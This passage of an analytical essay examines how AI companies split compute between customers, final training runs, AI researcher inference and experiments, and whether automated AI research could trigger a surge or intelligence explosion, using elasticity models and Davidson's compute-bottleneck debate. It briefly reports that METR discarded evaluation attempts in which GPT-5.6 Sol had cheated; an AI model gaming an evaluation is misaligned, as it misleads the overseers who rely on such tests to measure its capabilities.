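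The rise could have happened without OpenAI's leaders deciding to put research ahead of products. Researchers may have caused it by using coding agents more, within limits their managers were willing to relax. That is a much easier change than the one Helm-Burger had in mind, at least while the share is small.

### Customers, revenue and new chips

The main argument for a decision by company leaders is that customers want the same chips that researchers use. In July 2026 OpenAI described demand for models as growing faster than capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reports in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Companies in this position could sell much of the compute they give to researchers.

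Anthropic would give up a lot of revenue by moving compute from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, its compute for paying customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion of revenue, almost $7 for each dollar. Additional customers might pay less than the average, and sales partners take a share of the revenue. Still, research would usually lose if product and research managers competed for chips on the basis of this year's revenue, so someone with authority over both has to protect research's share.

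The leaders of one leading AI company, Anthropic, already appear to favor research over immediate sales. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that it does not disclose how it decides the split. But it kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use while customers were asking for more than it could supply. Part of that share went to final training runs and ordinary office work with Claude, so it doesn't show how much compute Anthropic uses to develop new algorithms.

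This also fits what Anthropic tells investors about its aims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said at the launch of GPT-5.6 that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Companies have reasons to exaggerate these claims to investors and customers, but leaders who believe that automated research will decide who wins would already be willing to give it chips.

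Over several years, the stock of chips that customers and researchers share can grow, because revenue helps to pay for more. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of revenue left from the first half of 2026, more than twice the lower estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. In the second quarter its revenue was 1,368 percent higher than a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs had risen by 300 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. A company that had turned customers away in 2025 to free chips for research would have had much less money for chips in 2026.

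Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Total compute spending grew by a factor of 3.8 and the share going to these uses by a factor of only 1.3, so most of the increase would have happened without any change in the split.

OpenAI's growth was similar. The electrical power of the data centres it uses roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same power. If a company's research compute only tripled every year, it would grow by a factor of 1.11 in about five weeks and by 1.56 in about five months. Ordinary growth would therefore give researchers, within months, as much extra compute as they would gain if the company gave up final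 runs and customers.

But companies reached their present pace of progress while their compute was growing very quickly, and a surge means going several times faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If so, another tripling may only keep research moving at about its usual speed.

New chips also arrive slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and that it buys short-term compute at a higher price when demand exceeds supply. If AI researchers became much better within six months, the company would have to rely mostly on chips it had already ordered. Helm-Burger's assumption of a nearly fixed stock is reasonable over so short a period, and additional chips for research would have to come from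 other uses.

### The contracts behind the chips

Long contracts make it risky to divert those chips from serving customers. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), while Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the filing to roughly $800 billion, some of it conditional. The five largest deals would cost an estimated average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

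Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and that its compute commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. This gives Anthropic's leaders a strong reason to keep customers well supplied.

If demand did slow, however, the same contracts would leave Anthropic paying for chips it could not fill with customers, and giving them to researchers would cost little more. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion, which would cover about 15 months at $103 billion a year, before salaries and other costs. A company that expected a surge to pay off within a year could conceivably risk relying on its reserves, but it would still need customers if it expected the payoff to take three years.

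So the third premise is most plausible for a sudden surge, when new chips cannot arrive in time. In a slower surge, leaders who want more research would do better to keep selling products and buying chips. How they use their research budget is likely to matter more than whether they cut products.

### If leaders stay with scaling

Helm-Burger's reply to those who doubted that leaders would change course was that if scaling still paid, powerful AI might arrive soon anyway.

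This works only if scaling makes models more capable. Leaders may also leave the split alone because they have contracts to honour, or because customers will pay well for models much like today's. In that case there could be no shift, no surge and no particular reason to expect AGI soon. Anthropic's high revenue per dollar of compute shows that customers value its models, but not how much a larger final run would improve them.

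Recent history does not fit neatly with the choice Helm-Burger described between scaling and research. He was right that progress could continue without a dramatic pivot, but larger final training runs were not the main reason. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in 2023 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster, about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Capabilities kept improving, partly through the new post-training methods and the experiments behind them.

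Epoch AI expected those runs to start growing again. By one estimate in the essay, companies could raise the compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. This added little to the total at first because post-training began as a tiny part of it, but at that rate it would soon use as much compute as the rest of the run. Further gains from the method would then require larger training budgets, and final runs and experiments would compete for compute more intensely than in 2024.

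It is uncertain how soon scaling might lead to AI that can take over research. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, in June 2026 and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development (METR, 2026). After discarding attempts in which the model had cheated, METR estimated that it could handle tasks of about 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider these numbers robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, so the conclusion is already somewhat dated.

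In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether AI was contributing enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more labour or compute. They concluded that it was not yet, but that its contribution appeared to be increasing. Until that contribution is large enough, companies that rely on scaling need a growing supply of chips.

That supply may last only a few more years at the recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending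 every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when growth slows, because chips would still improve and a company can do research with the compute it has. But the case for powerful AI arriving soon through scaling is strongest for the years before the slowdown. If it has not arrived by then, leaders can no longer count on next year's chips to provide enough compute for customers, final runs and experiments, and they will find it harder to avoid Helm-Burger's question about priorities.

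## Dividing compute between AI researchers and their experiments

After a company decides how much compute to give research, it must divide that compute between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Helm-Burger's first premise was that a surge needs more of both. In the strictest case, min(*D*, *R*), only one split makes sense, because any extra compute given to one side at the other's expense adds nothing. Economists use a looser model, in which adding compute to only one side still helps somewhat, and which can be used to calculate the best split.

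### Three inputs to research effort

Cunningham and colleagues combine human labour (*L*), research inference (*K*) and experiment compute (*E*) into one quantity, research effort. How fast algorithms improve then depends only on research effort and on how good the algorithms already are. In this model, a given amount of effort is equally useful whether it comes from people, AI researchers or experiments, so economists can use the history of human research to reason about automated research.

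They work with elasticities rather than commit to a formula for how the three inputs combine. The right formula would depend on how people and AI systems differ as researchers, which they think nobody understands well.

### Why spending follows elasticities

Suppose a company spends $10 million a month on research inference and $40 million on experiments, and both have an elasticity of 0.2. One percent more of either raises effort by 0.2 percent, but it costs $100,000 for inference and $400,000 for experiments. The company should therefore move money from experiments to inference until an extra dollar adds the same effort in either use. If both elasticities stay at 0.2, this happens when it spends $25 million on each.

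The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If a company spends *S* on an input with elasticity *ε*, one percent more of the input costs *S*/100 and raises effort by *ε* percent. The gain per dollar is therefore proportional to *ε*/*S*. If this ratio differs between two inputs, the company can get more effort for the same money by shifting spending to the input with the higher ratio. When the company has minimised its costs, the ratio is the same for every input, so spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity.

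Cunningham and colleagues also assume that doubling every input doubles effort. The elasticities then sum to one, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. The assumption is harmless because effort has no natural unit. If doubling every input less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work, the model accounts for this in the step from effort to algorithmic progress.

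For a research team with a fixed total of compute, the rule becomes

*K* / *E* = (elasticity of inference) / (elasticity of experiments).

It applies to chip-hours as well as dollars, provided that a chip-hour costs the same in both uses.

A company's spending therefore measures how much AI researchers contribute to its research if the company has found the cheapest mix of inputs. It may not have, in which case its spending reflects only what its managers believe about each input. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute grew 100-fold in six months, so the share at the start of 2026 would have been a poor guide to how valuable coding inference was by July.

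Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on the share of R&D spending that goes to research inference. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track their compute by use, with separate entries for experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. Comparing internal inference with inference for customers would help to distinguish growing automation from ordinary company growth. Chan and colleagues expect that companies already track compute closely, so the main difficulty would be deciding how to categorize each job.

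OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to giving such a figure. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices outside developers pay, and the 90th-percentile member used more than $7,000. If use per person follows a lognormal distribution, as very uneven quantities often do, the average would be about $3,800 a day. A thousand people would then use $1.4 billion of inference a year, or 5 to 6 percent of a $25 billion research budget.

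This is only a rough indication of scale, because OpenAI does not give the number of people, its figures leave out some agent use, and the compute probably costs OpenAI less than the price it charges. But the figures suggest that research inference is no longer negligible and that most of the research budget still goes elsewhere.

### An invented example

To see what a better split could achieve, suppose that human labour is fixed and that

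effort = *K*^0.2 × *E*^0.5.

The exponents are invented. In a formula of this kind they are also the elasticities, so the best ratio of inference compute to experiment compute is 2 to 5. Of 100 units of compute, 28.6 would go to inference and 71.4 to experiments.

| Inference / experiments | Effort relative to a 1/99 split |
|---|---|
| 1 / 99 | 1.00 |
| 5 / 95 | 1.35 |
| 10 / 90 | 1.51 |
| 20 / 80 | 1.64 |
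| 28.6 / 71.4 | 1.66 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.55 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.78 |

If a company gives 1 percent of its compute to AI researchers and 99 percent to experiments, moving to the best split cuts its experiment compute by 28 percent but raises its effort by a factor of 1.66. Doubling total compute at the best split would raise effort by a factor of 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62. So a company that gives its AI researchers very little compute could gain about as much by dividing its chips better as a company already at the best split would gain by doubling its chips.

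Most of this gain comes from the first nine units moved to inference, which raise effort by half. The next 18.6 add only another 10 percent. Anything from 20 to 50 units of inference gives at least 93 percent of the maximum effort, so managers don't need to know the elasticities precisely, but they should avoid leaving inference at 1 percent.

In this example, a better split alone does not produce a surge. Even if progress rises in proportion to effort, a company that starts with 1% of its research compute on inference and 99% on experiments needs 4.8 times as much compute, divided in the best way, to progress five times as fast. The example also supports a weaker version of Helm-Burger's first premise. Starting from the best split, ten times as much compute for inference alone multiplies effort by 1.6, while ten times as much for both inference and experiments multiplies it by five.

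OpenAI's experience in 2026 is consistent with this. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

### When AI labour adds to human labour

The formula has an obvious flaw. With no research inference at all, effort is zero, although people did AI research for decades without help from AI. Suppose instead that AI labour simply adds to human labour:

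effort = (*L* + *aK*)^0.5 × *E*^0.5.

Here *a* is the amount of work that one unit of inference does. The exponent on labour is 0.5 because labour now includes both human and AI work. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work and the company has 100 units of compute, as before. To match the human staff, the AI researchers would need every chip if *a* is 1, but only 1 percent of the chips if *a* is 100.

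At the best split, one more unit of compute adds as much effort through labour as through experiments, so *a*/(100 + *aK*) = 1/*E*. Since *E* = 100 − *K*, the best amount of inference is 50 − 50/*a*, or zero if *a* is 1 or less.

| Work per unit of inference (*a*) | Best share for inference | Effort relative to research without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.34 |
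| 10 | 45% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 5.05 |

When AI researchers do little work per chip, the company should use every chip for experiments. As they do more work per chip, the best share for inference rises quickly at first and then levels off just below half. The effort they add is almost nothing when that share reaches a quarter, but it keeps growing long after the share has leveled off.

The split also matters more than in the earlier example. At *a* = 100, a company that gives inference 1 percent of its chips gets 1.4 times the research effort it would have without AI, and 3.1 times if it gives inference 10 percent. To reach five times, it must give up nearly half its experiment compute. Here a shift within the research budget can produce a surge, but only if AI labour needs very little compute and can replace human labour completely.

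Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines when AI and human labour add up in this way. The model treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. People and compute go wherever they raise total research most. While AI can do only a limited share of the tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their time limits total research. When AI can do enough of the tasks, people also do tasks that AI could do, and the two kinds of labour add up.

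Suppose AI researchers supply nine times as much work as the human staff. In Tadepalli's model, the combined total is ten times the human staff's work only if AI can do at least 90 percent of the tasks. If AI can do half of them, the total is about 4.2 times the human staff's work, using the paper's central value for how easily one task can replace another. The last row of the table is therefore a best case, in which AI researchers do almost every kind of research work.

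But this model includes only the compute used for AI researchers' inference, not for experiments, so the company never has to cancel an experiment to run another AI researcher. Tadepalli acknowledges this limit and leaves the division of compute between inference, experiments and training to future research. The paper also estimates whether AI is improving fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, but that estimate does not show how a company should split its chips.

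### How much work a unit of inference does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates *a* from OpenAI's inference compute, which it calculates could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human workday. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

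If that were right, 1 percent of this inference compute would do the work of 200,000 people. OpenAI's research lab had about 500 people in 2025. Under the additive assumption, human labour would therefore hardly matter, and the best split of compute would be close to half and half.

The real number is probably much smaller. A model that generates 500,000 tokens during a task has not necessarily done a day's worth of useful research. The calculation also assumes that AI researchers as good as human experts will need no more compute to run than today's models. Actual use is also far lower: in mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Even when the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the cases, which used up some of the human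 labour the agents were supposed to add to.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) examines the tradeoff more directly. In each of eight AI research tasks, one model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed model writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip. The designer can use up to 40 hours of chip time. The paper compares the chip time the designer needs with the chip time the best human expert on the task needed to reach the same score.

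They then varied how much Anthropic's Opus 5.0 reasoned as the designer. The more it reasoned, the more efficiently it used experiment compute. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. It often wrote numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping a run early and searched the literature more widely. This version used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the same model at its ordinary maximum setting, for 53 percent more in total cost. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect on efficiency could be zero or a small loss.

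If the central estimate is right, the extra reasoning cost more than it saved on one chip. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, and working 1.38 times as efficiently saves about $28 of that. The extra reasoning cost about $140. If it saved the same proportion of a larger run, it would break even with about five chips per experiment and save far more than it cost with a thousand.

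The right share for inference therefore depends heavily on the size of the experiments. An average run with Opus 5.5, the best model tested, cost $282. Assuming the run used its full 40 hours of chip time, inference accounted for $182 of that, or almost two thirds. If the experiments had used a thousand chips with the same amount of inference, inference would have been about 0.2 percent of the cost. A team testing many ideas on small models might reasonably spend more on AI researchers than on experiments, while a team testing a few changes near full scale would spend almost everything on experiments.

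The inference share in TasteVal also depends on ordinary engineering choices. When one model both designed and coded the experiments, inference cost about half as much as with separate models, and performance was statistically indistinguishable. In an early trial, a small change that let the designer reuse more of its previous computation cut its inference costs to about a fifth without affecting its results. Companies that are still learning to run AI researchers may have many similar savings left to find.

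### What moves the split

If inference comes to need less compute, whether more chips should go to AI researchers depends on how well their labour can replace experiments. In the first invented formula, the best split stays at 28.6/71.4 however little compute inference needs, and the company gets more work from the same chips. In the additive formula, the best share for inference rises. For example, halving the compute needed for inference raises *a* from 2 to 4 and the best share from 25 to 37.5 percent. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of reasoning, the share falls. Suppose each experiment takes one unit of compute to design and four to run, so the split is 20/80. If inference then needs half as much compute, the split moves to 11/89, because the company needs fewer chips to design experiments and can run more of them.

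Inference has been getting cheaper, partly because of work by AI systems. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the core programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, which helped to cut the cost of serving models by 20 percent. It also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check, which made token generation at least 15 percent more efficient. Some of the compute used for experiments therefore made later inference cheaper, so the two uses were not purely in competition.

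More capable models also do more work per chip. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Estimates of how training and inference compute substitute for each other imply that one more point on this index has the same effect as 16 to 35 percent more inference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which compounds to a gain of between 11-fold and 120-fold. This range is too wide to give a precise present value of *a*, and the underlying estimates date from 2023. But it suggests that *a* can change by a factor of ten within about a year, so a company that sets its split once a year could be far from the best split for most of that time.

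A better model may also use more inference for each task, since it can usefully reason for longer and take on more kinds of work. In the OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily use rose from about $150–165 in June and early July to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers also used agents more for technical help and for monitoring runs, in addition to writing code. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

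Experiments can also become more efficient, since better training methods save compute in trial runs as well as in final ones. If experiments and inference become more efficient at the same rate, the split doesn't need to change. Some experiments also consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so faster token generation means the experiment needs less compute.

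However, if Cunningham and colleagues are right, the compute needed to run AI researchers may fall faster than the compute needed to test their more ambitious ideas. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as faster inference, as opposed to new model architectures, which take a lot.

### Estimates of the future split

Few numerical forecasts exist of how companies will divide their research compute once AI does most of the research. One commenter on an online forum guessed that experiments would use at least five times as much compute as inference, and possibly far more if long reasoning didn't matter much. AI researchers would then get at most a sixth of the compute. If companies choose the best split, the guess also implies that the elasticity of experiments is at least five times that of inference.

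The same participant supported the guess with a calculation. At $2 per chip-hour, an AI researcher with 2,000 chips for its experiments would use about $35 million of experiment compute a year. According to OpenAI's figures, the heaviest tenth of users in its research organisation each use at least $7,000 of inference a day. At $7,000 a day, inference costs about $2.6 million a year, and experiments would cost 14 times as much. This ratio depends on the assumption of 2,000 chips. With 100 chips, experiments would cost $1.8 million a year and inference would make up more than half of the total.

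Another forum estimate was that if a company's compute suddenly fell to a fifth of its previous level, algorithmic progress would slow by a factor of about 2 with only human researchers. Once AI did all the research, progress would slow by a factor of about 3.5, because the company would lose AI researchers as well as experiments.

The forum participant assumed that, with human researchers, progress varies with roughly the square root of experiment compute, so cutting compute to a fifth would slow progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. An exponent of 0.43, derived from a survey of forecasters, gives a factor of 2.0. With AI researchers, the cut would also reduce the number working in parallel to a fifth. The participant gave this an exponent of 0.25, half the value for a change in their speed, because ten researchers working side by side achieve less than one working ten times as fast. The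 combined slowdown is 5^(0.5 + 0.25), or 3.3 times. The participant rounded this up to 3.5, mainly because experiments would probably matter even more once research was automated.

These exponents, an elasticity of 0.25 for inference and 0.5 for experiments, also imply that a third of research compute should go to AI researchers, twice the share in the first forum estimate. Both estimates are guesses, but under either one, experiments should get most of the compute. A company would give AI researchers half only if it believed that extra labour was worth at least as much as extra experiments.

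Under the same exponents, five times as much research compute would make progress 2.2 times as fast with human researchers and 3.3 times as fast with automated ones. Automation would therefore give leaders a stronger reason than they have now to move chips into research, although they could still take only a limited number of chips from other uses.

### Engineers who use no chips

All of this assumes that AI researchers are worth the chips they take from experiments. One could object that human engineers need no inference, so a company short of chips could hire more people and keep every chip for experiments.

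The usual reply is that a company can spend money on chips instead of salaries. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their human experts' time at $119 an hour, which would rent an H100 for about 48 hours at the price they used. An AI researcher that does an hour of expert work with less than 48 H100-hours of inference therefore costs less than the expert, and the company can spend the difference on experiments.

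This reply is weaker when a company can't get more chips at the market price, because a chip-hour is then worth whatever the company gives up to free it. For Anthropic in early 2026, that was almost $7 of customer revenue per dollar of compute. Valuing all the compute in an average Opus 5.5 run at seven times its price raises the cost of the run from $282 to about $2,000. The human experts took a median of 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 in salary alone. The AI researcher is still much cheaper on these tasks, but the tasks are self-contained and have a clear score, unlike much of the work at an AI company.

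A company can also have both people and AI researchers. People who use no chips remain worth employing as long as they do useful work, and AI researchers can do work that the staff have no time for.

The objection is strongest where a company already has more good ideas than it can test. Extra labour then adds little, whether it comes from people or from AI, but only AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Moving more compute to inference would slow the research unless the AI researchers could learn more from each remaining experiment.

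## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce experiments

Suppose a company could run as many AI researchers as it wanted, while its compute for experiments stayed the same. In the invented formulas above, research effort would keep rising with the number of AI researchers, though more and more slowly. In the strictest case, min(*D*, *R*), it would stop rising as soon as their experiments used all the compute available for them. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours described a case between these two, in which more engineers make faster progress but even an infinite number of them can achieve only a limited amount in five minutes.

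A surge is possible only if this ceiling is several times the present pace of progress. Estimates range from a ceiling of about twice that pace to no ceiling.

### The formula and its ceiling

Cunningham and colleagues note that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the others. Economists often represent this with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is constant:

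*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

In Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson applies this formula to AI research. *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *L* is research labour, and *K* is the compute used in experiments, excluding research inference. All three are multiples of their present values, so *K* = *L* = 1 gives *Y* = 1. The weight *α* is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute at today's mix of inputs. Davidson sets it to 0.5, which makes labour and compute equally important at the start.

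The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), which has no ceiling. As *ρ* becomes more negative, it gets harder to replace one input with the other, and the formula approaches the strictest case.

If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, a negative *ρ* makes *L*^*ρ* shrink towards zero, so the pace approaches a ceiling of *α*^(1/*ρ*). With equal weights, this ceiling is 2^(−1/*ρ*), which is about 6 at *ρ* = −0.4 and 32 at *ρ* = −0.2.

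| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour needed to go five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None | 25 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 34 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 54 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | About 1,700 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |

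The first four rows hardly differ with ten times the labour. But reaching Lifland's fivefold threshold for a surge takes 54 times the labour at *ρ* = −0.2 and about 1,700 times at −0.4.

A company might not be able to stay at the ceiling either. As researchers use up the easier improvements, each new one tends to take more experiments, so with a fixed amount of compute, progress would eventually slow.

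### The evidence from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argues that if AI research is similar, AI systems improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would stall before making those algorithms ten times as efficient. Davidson was not sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, but he calculated that an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4, which means that even unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

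A factory is a poor model of an AI company, but sceptics also cite the history of AI. Epoch AI points out that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, each at about three to four times a year. Its earlier essay *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that better hardware contributes to this progress by letting researchers try more complex ideas, some of which turn out to save compute. The match is only suggestive, since growing interest in AI could have brought in both more chips and more talented people.

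Past automation did not cause a surge. Programmers have written libraries that save other researchers a lot of coding, language models now write code, and laboratories have bought labour-saving equipment. According to Epoch AI, the gains for research were rather marginal. This suggests that the tasks people still had to do limited overall progress, though Epoch AI concedes that this evidence doesn't directly show how well labour can replace experiments.

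Sceptics can strengthen their case by questioning the equal weights. If companies spend in proportion to elasticities, *α* should be the share of research spending that goes to compute. Parker Whitfill, an economist, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute's share 59 percent. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill guess that the share lies between 59 and 75 percent and take two thirds as their central estimate. Raising *α* from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from about 6 to 2.8 at *ρ* = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at *ρ* = −0.2.

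These ceilings depend heavily on which compute is counted. Counting all of the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 on R&D compute outside final training runs raises compute's share to 87 percent and lowers the ceiling at *ρ* = −0.2 to about 2. But not all of that compute went to experiments, and the salary figure may leave out stock given to staff, so the true weight of experiments could be well below 87 percent.

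Ho and Whitfill also show that compute can stop progress from accelerating by itself even if *ρ* is 0. Such acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of the algorithms. Their central estimates meet this condition if labour is the only input. If compute has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, labour's effect is only a third as large, and none of their estimates meet it. A surge that doesn't feed on itself would still be possible, but making progress five times as fast would take 125 times the labour.

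Epoch AI calls its evidence low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. But it concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone should be considered unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks economic estimates of *ρ*, which he was told range from −1.2 to −0.15, are only weak evidence about AI research. Such estimates are difficult to make even for ordinary industries. This difficulty makes them less reliable but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Most of his other replies, however, are reasons to think that *ρ* is closer to zero in AI research.

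Most estimates measure what happens within about a year when a business takes on more labour without more capital. Over longer periods, economists tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily, and *ρ* = 0 fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that new workers at first lack equipment, but people later invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson argues that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years.

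This is a good reason not to treat a one-year estimate as permanent. But a company may need experiments to find out which new research methods work, and fast thinking does not shorten a training run. Long-run growth is also an imperfect comparison, because economies accumulate capital over decades, while a company in a sudden surge is limited to the chips it already has.

Davidson adds an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers work out an experiment's results by doing all its arithmetic in their heads. In principle, then, labour can completely replace experiment compute. This would not help a company that runs its AI researchers and experiments on the same chips, because reasoning through the arithmetic would take far more compute than running the experiment.

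The manufacturing data also cover a narrow range. In typical studies the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a surge might increase research labour a thousandfold or more. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 41 percent if *ρ* is 0, by 40 percent if it is −0.2 and by 38 percent if it is −0.4. A ceiling of six would therefore be hard to distinguish from no ceiling by measuring output over that range. Economists can learn more from how firms change their mix of inputs as wages change, but they still have to assume that *ρ* stays the same far outside the range they observe.

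That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill criticise models that predict an intelligence explosion for a similar reason. Economists designed those models for inputs that grow a few percent a year, and the models put no limit on how many people can usefully work in parallel. The narrow range of the data therefore weakens the prediction of a low ceiling but gives little support to a high one.

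Davidson puts more weight on the fact that economic estimates count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey by the AI forecasters Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, which asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related criticism of simple growth models, in which better algorithms only let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The paper considers such models something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

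But smarter researchers do not necessarily raise the ceiling. If one brilliant researcher does the work of a hundred ordinary ones, *L* rises a hundredfold and the ceiling stays where it was. To raise it, the researcher has to get more out of each experiment. Making every experiment twice as informative would be equivalent to doubling *K*, and would raise the ceiling at *ρ* = −0.2 from 32 to 64. The survey answer of six times does not separate these two effects. Ho and Whitfill add that there is very little data on how much research an increase in intelligence is worth.

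Davidson also argues from the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent AI researchers could not speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could not speed it up thirtyfold. They could run smaller experiments, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck in AI. This argument is the most direct support for his range of *ρ*, but it relies on his own judgement and on conversations with researchers. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

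The last of these replies is that a company needs only one route to better AI. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research as a whole. But researchers might instead improve the software that helps a model plan and use tools, or use a model's own output to train its successor. If one route needs few large experiments, they can concentrate on it. A single value of *ρ* for all AI research could therefore be misleading. Davidson does not show how much progress any of these routes would allow, and using a model's output as training data takes a lot of compute for both inference and training. A company that switched to the routes needing the least compute might progress very fast at first, then reach the bottleneck once the easy gains were gone.

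Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, which helps only if small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow.

### A range for *ρ* and what it implies

Davidson concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and says that the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference is small when labour grows tenfold, but it is already large when labour grows a thousandfold. Research would then run at 10 times its original pace if *ρ* is −0.2, and 32 times if *ρ* is 0. Either would be a surge, but it is harder to tell whether AI researchers will supply that much labour.

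Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better algorithms alone will make a company's training compute at least 100,000 times as effective in less than a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so his threshold amounts to about ten years of ordinary software progress in one year. That is much more than a fivefold surge would bring, so someone could consistently think it unlikely and still expect a fivefold surge.

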